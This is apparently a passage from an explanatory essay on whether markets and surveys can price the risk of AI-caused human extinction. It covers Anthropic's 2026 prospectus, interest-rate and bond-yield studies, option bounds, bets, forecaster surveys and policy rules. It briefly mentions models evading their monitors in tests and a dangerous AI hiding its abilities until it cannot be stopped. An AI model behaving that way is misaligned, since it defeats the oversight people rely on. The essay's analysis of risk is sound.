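Oman Observer's *Pricing existential risk* (2022), a commentary on Berezin's note, accepts that nobody can hedge an apocalypse but rejects his conclusion that investors should largely ignore one. A share's value depends on future dividends, and there would be none after a nuclear war. A 2% yearly chance of nuclear war would lower the value of the company with a level income by a fifth, just as a 2% chance of bankruptcy did. If investors overlook this, shares are too expensive, and the "apocalypse-denial bubble" could burst even without a war.

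Berezin's advice is sound for someone who has to hold some asset for a year and expects other investors' fears to stay the same, but wrong for someone who could spend the money now or who expects other investors to become more afraid before any war. An investor who sells because she expects that fear is betting on a change of opinion, and she makes no money if the war comes first.

### Harm outside the share price

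A share price also leaves out harm to people who don't own the company. Suppose an AI developer is worth $1 trillion. A riskier way of building its next model would raise its value to $1.1 trillion but carry a 2% chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage to other people. Because its owners have limited liability, the company is worth 0.98 × $1.1 trillion, or $1.078 trillion, if it takes the risk, and its share price rises by 7.8%. Even if the victims received everything the company owned, their expected loss would be 0.02 × ($10 trillion − $1.1 trillion), or $178 billion, which is more than twice the owners' $78 billion gain.

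Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, listed its shares in November 2026, pricing 980 million of them at $83 each, about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which includes the preliminary prospectus, discusses dangers that few companies have had to mention. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's statement that people inside and outside it fear advanced AI could, without proper safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic adds that its own safeguards are incomplete and that people have already circumvented them. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports its warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

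Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that the risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta. The length is a poor guide to how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Investors can sue a company that hid a danger, as Basic's investors did over its merger talks, so Anthropic's lawyers have good reason to list everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing downplays the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of controlling AI as mostly routine.

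The filing repeatedly describes harm to the world as a cost to the business. In the passages Ortutay quotes, Anthropic warns that a serious accident with any company's AI could bring a public backlash and new regulation that "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus leaves out the harm Anthropic's products might do to everyone else, and wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". Prospectuses normally leave this out because they are meant to tell investors how they might lose money, so neither the prospectus nor the share price measures the danger to the public.

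Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. This may make its managers more careful, but it doesn't add the public's losses to the share price. If investors expected Anthropic to give up profits for safety, measures that reduced the danger could also lower the share price.

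Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. An investor who agreed could still have paid $83 a share, because extinction would have ruined any other investment too. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, says he worries far less about AI ending humanity than about failures "with real financial consequences". That priority makes sense for someone managing money, whatever he believes about extinction.

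### Doom, riches and interest rates

Fear of extinction might still affect how much people save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a forum post that people have less reason to save if they expect to be dead in 20 years or expect AI to make them rich. If many people had either expectation, borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings, and real (after-inflation) interest rates would rise. The three developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

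Consider a saver who gives up a dollar of spending today and gets 1 + *r* dollars next year if she is alive. Let *g* be the growth of her spending, γ how quickly an extra dollar loses value to her as she gets richer, β the weight she gives to next year compared with this one, and δ the chance of extinction within the year. In a simple version of the model, she is indifferent between saving the dollar and spending it when

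1 + r = (1 + g)^γ / (β(1 − δ)).

Without δ, this is a form of a rule Frank Ramsey published in 1928. If β is 0.99, γ is 1, growth is 2% a year and there is no chance of extinction, the interest rate is 3.0%. Adding a 2% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 5.1%. Raising growth to 10% instead brings it to 11.1%.

Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. To support this, they showed that countries with faster growth, or higher expectations of it, tend to have higher real rates. There is less evidence that fear of extinction reduces saving. In 1986 the economist Joel Slemrod found that Americans had saved less when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock closer to midnight, but the clock had moved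 only about a dozen times.

Extinction risk also has a surprisingly small effect on interest rates. The table assumes that investors fully believe each probability and expect the risk to be spread evenly over 30 years.

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Addition to the 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

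If investors believed in the 5% risk that Katja Grace reports most AI researchers accept, the effect on real interest rates would be hard to detect, and even Amodei's 25% would add less than a percentage point. Rates change by that much for other reasons. Real rates rose in the first half of the 2020s, and Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe disagreement among economists about how much government borrowing, tariffs and AI affect them. A 2026 Reuters column links a rise in long-term yields to AI spending and hopes of higher productivity. Low real rates are therefore much stronger evidence that investors don't expect explosive economic growth than that they dismiss extinction. The risk would be easier to detect if investors expected it soon, since a 25% chance within ten years would add 2.9 percentage points to ten-year rates.

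Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on the kind of growth. If growth brings new goods, such as a treatment that adds 20 healthy years, people may save more to afford them. Uncertainty can also increase saving. Someone whose income is equally likely to double or to halve will be 25% richer on average. But if γ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to her if her income doubles and twice as much if it halves, so on average she values a future dollar 25% more than a present one. A worker who thinks AI will either enrich her or take her job may therefore save more, which lowers interest rates.

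Other mechanisms would raise interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that the people who are richest when transformative AI arrives will control most of its labour. Competition to build up wealth beforehand would then push one-year interest rates to 10–16%. Actual rates are far lower, so most investors either don't expect this or aren't acting on it.

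A more basic objection is that few people can profit from correcting the market. Someone who expects extinction can borrow for 30 years and spend the money, but lenders want collateral and regular repayments, so she can't bring much of her spending forward. Defenders of the argument reply that traders can profit before extinction happens. At a real interest rate of 2%, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years costs about $55. If the rate rises to 4%, the price falls to $31, and a trader who sold the bond short makes $24. If extinction happens before other traders come to expect it, she never has to repay what she owes.

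The reply works well for traders who expect rapid growth, because other investors will notice the growth when it arrives, but less well for those who expect a sudden extinction, which may come without any earlier event to change other investors' minds. If the rate falls to 1% while the short seller waits, he loses $19 and may have to close the trade, like arbitrageurs who run out of money before prices correct.

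Investors may also lack an informed view of extinction risk. Chow and colleagues point out that financial markets are often very good at combining information, and that a trader who foresaw much higher interest rates could make a fortune. This gives investors a strong reason to study whether AI will transform growth, but little reason to study whether it will cause human extinction.

### Bond yields around model releases

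If investors take transformative AI seriously, bond yields should move when investors learn something about it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, last revised July 2026) tests this using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

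The timing could be a coincidence, since many other events moved bond markets in those years. Andrews and Farboodi compared the falls in yields with changes around randomly chosen dates, and found that at many maturities the falls were larger than chance would normally produce. They also found that yields fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus moved their forecasts for general AI earlier.

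A fall in interest rates is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts if faster AI progress makes riches or extinction more likely. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, the average AI release lowered either investors' expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Extreme outcomes include extinction and a world so rich that money no longer matters. The paper's first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), showed that an observer cannot use asset prices to tell "doom" from "bliss", because investments are worthless in both.

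The model's figures are hard to accept when added up. Thirty releases that each cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points would cut it by 2.9 points in total. Unless other news kept raising it, investors in 2022 must have thought the chance was at least 2.9% a year, or nearly 60% over 30 years, and few investors have ever talked as if they believed that.

Several papers from 2026 offer explanations for falling yields that do not involve extinction. Andrews and Farboodi cite work in which AI's gains go to wealthy households, who save much of them in safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that faster growth would make US government debt safer. An extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the debt's value and lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points if markets fully allowed for it. Björkegren (2025),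 in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models that anyone can download and modify, and found that yields moved in the opposite direction after those releases. The combined effect of AI releases on yields may therefore be smaller than the first results suggested. In contrast to falling yields, technology companies' investment implies that people expect high but very uncertain growth, according to Andrews and Farboodi's summary of Wachter and Wachter (2026), *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*.

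The yields are decent evidence that investors pay attention to AI progress. They can't be used to estimate the chance of extinction, because the same fall in yields could mean that investors fear extinction less, expect less future wealth, or think the government is less likely to default.

### Bounds from smaller disasters

The economist Robin Hanson tried to approach extinction from below, through disasters that leave some investors alive. In Overcoming Bias' *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, he used a model by Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang, who had worked out what sudden losses of capital would explain the behaviour of American share returns and the economy from 1947 to 2008. In their model, the chance of at least one shock that destroys more than a fraction *L* of all capital within *T* years is

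1 − exp[−λT(1 − L)^α].

They estimated λ at 0.734 and α at 23.17, which means a shock about every 1.4 years with an average loss of 4%. These values give a 57% chance of losing at least 15% of capital in one shock within 50 years. Hanson extended the formula to 200 years and much larger losses. He calculated a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of a shock that destroys half of all capital, and a one in a hundred trillion chance of one that destroys 80%. He accepted that markets would not price extinction itself, but asked how likely extinction could be if speculators saw almost no chance of losing 95% of capital.

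The answer depends heavily on α. Hanson also tried 6.27, which other economists had estimated from historical falls in consumption. With that value, the chance of losing half of all capital rose to 85%, and the chance of losing 80% rose to 0.6%, several hundred billion times the first estimate. Both figures come from extending a curve fitted to much smaller losses. Hanson conceded that the method would miss very large disasters that follow a different pattern from small ones. Human extinction caused by AI would probably not follow the pattern of recessions.

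Hanson challenged people who expect worse than market prices imply to buy options that pay out mainly in huge disasters. The price of a single such option puts an upper limit on the probability of disaster. Suppose a share index stands at 5,000, and an option to sell it at 3,500 in a year costs $20. A disaster that at least halved the index would make the option worth $1,000 or more. Ignoring interest, the risk-neutral probability of such a disaster can't be above 20/1,000, or 2%, because otherwise the option would be worth more than $20. Survivors would badly need the money, so investors' real-world probability should be lower than the risk-neutral one.

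The bound assumes that the option would pay out after the disaster. If investors thought the exchange had only a 50% chance of still working, the bound would double to 4%. The worse the disaster, the less we can infer about it from the option's price, and we can infer nothing about extinction.

### Bets that pay in advance

Two people can bet on human extinction by paying the pessimist first, since nobody could collect afterward. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people learn to control it. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

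If both men could earn 2% a year after inflation, $100 would grow to about $129 in 13 years. The bet is fair if the expected repayment is also $129, which requires a 65% chance of survival and a 35% chance of doom. Caplan gains on average if the chance of doom is below 35%, and Yudkowsky gains if it is higher.

The implied 35% is a weak guide to either man's belief, because the bet is also a loan. Yudkowsky repays double the money after 13 years, which amounts to interest of 5.5% a year above inflation, less than most credit cards charge. Somebody who needed cash might accept those terms without expecting the world to end, and extinction would spare them from repaying an ordinary loan too. Caplan has to allow for the chance that Yudkowsky can't or won't pay, so even a lender who thought extinction impossible might demand a higher repayment. With only $100 at stake, other motives can matter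 too. Yudkowsky said, at least partly in jest, that he wanted to take advantage of Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets.

Larger bets would make these problems worse. A lender of $1 million would want collateral, and a pessimist who set aside enough to repay the loan would have little left to enjoy. Such bets can show that someone is willing to act on a belief, but they are unlikely to form a market with a reliable price.

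### Disasters that leave someone to pay

Markets can price an AI disaster if most people, the courts and the banks survive it. Examples could be a cyberattack that causes $100 billion of damage, an engineered disease that kills 100,000 people, or a government order to shut down the leading models. Catastrophe bonds, insurance and prediction markets could all cover such events, though many insurers now exclude AI from ordinary policies.

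These prices could put an upper limit on the chance of extinction, given one further judgement. Suppose a contract that pays after a $100 billion AI disaster before 2040 costs 4 cents per dollar of payout. Let *s* be the share of possible extinctions from AI before that date that would follow such a disaster, with enough time in between for buyers to collect and spend the money. If traders are well informed and the price is at least as high as their real-world probability, then

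P(extinction) ≤ 0.04/s.

If half of the possible extinctions would follow a smaller disaster, the limit is 8%. If only a tenth would, the limit is 40%, which rules out very little. No market can supply this share, *s*, because it depends on whether a dangerous AI would fail visibly first or hide its abilities until it could no longer be stopped.

Contracts on lesser disasters would also provide some of the information that share prices leave out. An exchange could list a contract for each developer on whether its models will cause at least $10 billion of damage to other people. If one developer's contract cost 3 cents and its rival's cost 1 cent, traders would probably think the first developer more dangerous, even if its shares were rising faster. The contracts would need precise rules for deciding whether an AI caused the damage and whose AI it was. Such rules can fail to cover the danger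 that buyers have in mind, as when the World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing for a deadly Ebola outbreak.

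## Whether public policy should use subjective risk estimates

Markets cannot price human extinction, so a government that wants a probability for it has to ask people. The best-known estimates come from a survey of AI researchers and a forecasting tournament.

### What researchers and forecasters answered

Katja Grace's statement that most AI researchers give at least 5% rests on surveys she led. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers collected in late 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. The survey asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some people gave much higher figures. Another 661 people considered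 only cases in which humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the narrower question should have received the lower figure.

Nearly all respondents also estimated the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 57.8% of them gave at least 5%. Grace is therefore right about the people who answered. For her statement to be true of everyone the researchers contacted, about 49% of those who didn't reply would also have to give at least 5%.

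Researchers worried about AI may have been more likely to answer the survey. But in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Grace points out that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of advanced AI also gave a median risk estimate of 5%, so worried researchers alone did not produce the result. A self-selected audience can give very different estimates: *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 50.5% among people at a public event at Harvard before it began.

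A representative sample can still be wrong, and Grace and her co-authors warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The wording of a question can also change the answers greatly. In a related study, members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for extinction from AI. Others, who saw examples of rare events such as death by lightning and answered in the form "1 in X", gave a median of 1 in 15 million. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject don't give lower figures than the rest. She also concedes that nobody knows how her respondents' 5% divides between literal extinction and disempowerment.

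In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts' median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The experts also disagreed with one another, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.25% to 12%. Participants could win money for persuading others, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly moved either side. The 22 people the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together disagreed even more.

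The tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures may be out of date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and the superforecasters' estimates had risen about twice as much as the experts'. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives newer estimates for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid.

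| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2.13% |
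| Experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |

Some alarming figures concern disasters much smaller than extinction. In *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Many risk frameworks treat a probability that high as intolerable, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But the researchers counted a $100 billion financial loss as a catastrophe, so these figures can't be compared with the estimates for extinction.

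### Narayanan and Kapoor's case, and the replies

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a good track record. They think forecasters of extinction from AI have none of these. Other writers have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these don't indicate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. By contrast, astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a track record doesn't help, because nobody can test forecasts of extinction.

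Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the suitability of a reference class is a matter of degree. Researchers could break an AI catastrophe into steps, as reactor engineers do with meltdowns, and measure some of them, such as how often a model evades its monitors in tests. They would still have to guess whether a model that evaded its monitors could overpower humanity, and that guess would account for most of the uncertainty.

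Narayanan and Kapoor also point to the spread of the estimates. The 75th-percentile AI expert in the tournament gave an estimate at least 100 times that of the 25th-percentile superforecaster. A number that depends so heavily on who gives it is clearly not a measurement, but the disagreement doesn't justify acting as if the lowest estimates were correct.

They give several reasons to think the estimates are too high. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction, and neither group gets much evidence that could correct its views. The tournament provides some support for this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, and many members of that movement work on AI risk. However, other biases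 could make the estimates too low. Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, so they may never have considered the arguments for a higher figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the possibility of underestimates, because they think anyone who wants the state to restrict people's freedom must justify the numbers. A reader commenting on their essay objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. Nor can anyone be confident in the essay's claims that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The reader is right that those claims depend on an estimate too. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend them separately, but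 they can't do so by pointing out that other people's forecasts are unreliable.

Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that people who give up numbers still make the same judgements but express them less clearly. An engineer might call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050, and also "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy, though she thinks the second far less likely. A space agency might make different plans for a 5% chance and a 25% chance, and "unlikely" could mean either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that officials turn the numbers back into vague feelings anyway. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, which astonished experts. Alexander is right that a number communicates a judgement better than an adjective, but officials have no more reason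 to believe a guess because it is stated clearly.

Molly Hickman, one of the tournament's researchers, defends forecasts as aids to reasoning about policy. A series of forecasts can show how opinion responds to news. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of the next year at 34%. The figure rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. Forecasts can also show why people disagree. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. She thinks a huge AI-driven cyberattack has a 1% chance of happening, and would raise her estimate to 5% if it did. A worried colleague puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the chance of the attack at 80%. He would raise his estimate only to 12% after an attack, and should lower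 it to 2% if the attack never happens. An official can learn from these estimates that the two disagree mainly about what AI will soon be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections mostly don't apply to these uses, because they don't require the 0.1% or the 10% to be accurate.

Their political objection is harder to answer. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and must be able to explain its reasons to the public. If a government bans the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify, companies and users lose something they value. Telling them that the median researcher put the risk at 5% gives them no reasoning to examine.

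Grace answers a similar criticism in the FAQ by arguing that every policy already relies on a guess about the future, whether the government rushes a technology or regulates it. If the government permits a dangerous system, it exposes people who never agreed to the danger, and they can demand an explanation too. A reasonable person can reject "the risk is negligible" as easily as "the risk is 5%". Even if the state needs better reasons to forbid than to permit, states already restrict people's freedom to protect others from reactor accidents and terrorism without reliable data on how often either occurs.

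The political objection is right when a survey average is the whole justification for a costly ban. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, had experts study the evidence for months and compare their reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament for publishing its participants' arguments, though they think most of those arguments are speculation. They want officials to ignore surveys that report only combined numbers. That goes too far, because the survey is good evidence against the claim that people who build AI see no danger in it.

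Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to private decision-makers using forecasts of extinction, and say that companies may find them helpful. Their case against using the forecasts in public policy therefore can't depend on the forecasts being worthless, since worthless forecasts wouldn't help companies either. Presumably they treat governments differently because a company acting on a hunch risks mostly its own money.

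### How far extinction resembles bankruptcy

Traders who misjudge a bankruptcy lose money, while Grace's respondents received $50 whatever they answered. The accuracy of some play-money markets suggests that this difference matters less than it seems to. A reward for accuracy encourages people to look for evidence, which helps only if there is evidence to find.

The lack of similar past cases is a much more serious problem for estimates of extinction risk. A credit analyst can start from a recorded default rate and will seldom adjust it by a factor of a hundred. Extinction forecasters have no such rate to start from, so two careful forecasters can easily arrive at 0.1% and 10%. Officials should therefore treat any single extinction estimate as one point in a wide range, though they have less reason to do so with a default probability.

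Investors also find out within a few years whether a company has survived, and those who judged badly lose influence over prices. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that four months of argument changed so few minds because the participants lacked such feedback. People who don't expect to be embarrassed by a correction may look mainly for evidence that supports their existing view. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were. Slow feedback is a reason to distrust confident long-range forecasts from either side, and to prefer policies that a government can change as it learns more.

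The last difference is consent. A shareholder chooses to bear the risk of bankruptcy, can sell if she gets nervous, and can't lose more than she paid. Nobody can sell their exposure to human extinction, and people who would lose access to useful AI under a ban haven't consented to that loss either. Consent gives no reason to accept or reject a forecast, but it does affect who should decide. A company's owners can decide for themselves how much risk of bankruptcy to accept, but a danger to everyone calls for a public decision, with reasons that both sides can examine.

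The analogy therefore supports Grace's narrower point that institutions can take a subjective probability seriously even when the event can't be repeated, but it doesn't justify giving a survey median as much weight as a credit spread. The spread comes from people who have seen thousands of defaults and will soon learn whether they were right about this borrower.

### Deciding without one agreed number

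An official can sometimes choose a policy even if the experts never agree. Suppose a country has 100 million people, and informed estimates of the chance that AI kills all of them this century run from 0.1% to 10%. The government values each death prevented at $10 million, so their deaths would be a loss of $1,000 trillion. The government can adopt one of three measures or do nothing.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Net benefit if the chance is 0.1% | Net benefit if it is 10% |
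|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and incident reports | $5 billion | 1% | +$5 billion | +$995 billion |
| Licences for the largest models | $1 trillion | 20% | −$0.8 trillion | +$19 trillion |
| A long halt to AI development | $20 trillion | 50% | −$19.5 trillion | +$30 trillion |

Safety tests are worth their cost whether the chance is 0.1% or 10%, so they are better than nothing despite the hundredfold disagreement. The disagreement does matter for a halt, which is better than nothing only if the chance is above 4%. Of all the measures, tests are best if the chance is below about 0.5%, licences are best from there to about 6.3%, and a halt is best above that.

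Even an eightfold disagreement can matter if the estimates fall on different sides of one of these limits. The superforecasters' 0.38% would favour tests, while the tournament experts' 3% would favour licences. The choice of average can also matter, since the survey's median of 5% would favour licences but its mean of 16.2% would favour a halt.

One way to decide is to keep the whole range of probabilities and reject an option only if another is better at every probability in it. This rules out doing nothing, which is worse than safety tests at every probability from 0.1% to 10%. The government still has to choose among the other three options. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. Safety tests would qualify if they also caught ordinary faults. The reader who criticised their essay wanted policies that also help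 if the risk is high. Tests alone do little in that case, and would leave an expected loss of $99 trillion at a probability of 10%.

A second approach, which economists call minimax regret, is to choose a plan that does tolerably well whichever estimate is right. The government works out how far each measure could fall short of the best one available, then picks the measure with the smallest worst-case shortfall. If it chooses tests and the chance is really 10%, it ends up about $29 trillion worse off than with a halt. If it chooses a halt and the chance is 0.1%, it ends up about $19.5 trillion worse off than with tests. Licences could fall short by at most $11 trillion, so the government would choose them. This approach avoids the worst mistakes at both ends of the range, but the result depends on which measures the government compares.

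A precautionary approach gives most weight to the worst case. Under the strictest version, the government assumes that the highest credible estimate is correct, so here it would choose the halt. This rule is weak because one extreme estimate can determine the policy. If officials stopped treating any figure above 3% as credible, they would choose licences under the same rule. People who want a halt therefore have a reason to exaggerate the risk, and their opponents have a reason to discredit anyone with a high estimate.

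Precaution can also create dangers. If a halt delayed medical advances that would have prevented three million deaths, its cost would rise by $30 trillion, which would cancel its entire net benefit even at 10%. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, contains a milder version of precaution, under which governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Officials who follow it still need to estimate the danger to judge which measures are cost-effective.

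In the tournament, the disagreement hardly affected one decision. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several dangers to humanity. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, despite their very different estimates of the risk. They could agree because the question was where a little more effort would do the most good, and superforecasters, like experts, considered AI more likely to cause extinction than nuclear war or pandemics. They would probably have disagreed about whether to halt AI development.

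All three rules require someone to estimate how much of the risk each measure would remove, but people seldom ask forecasters about that. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because the developers who create the risk also try to control it. A forecaster who says 1% may think AI is fairly harmless, or may expect governments to impose strict regulations in time. In the second case, an official who took the 1% as a reason to drop the regulations would remove what kept the estimate low. The experts' newer estimates of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress don't solve this, because a world with slow progress may also be safer for other reasons.

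A government can rely less on current risk estimates by acting in stages. It could start with safety tests and pass a law that requires licences after a specified warning. Space agencies have similarly agreed in advance what to do if an asteroid's impact probability passes 1%. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Some panel members expected such events to lead to protective rules before anything far worse could happen. But the licences would come too late if the first serious failure left no chance to respond.
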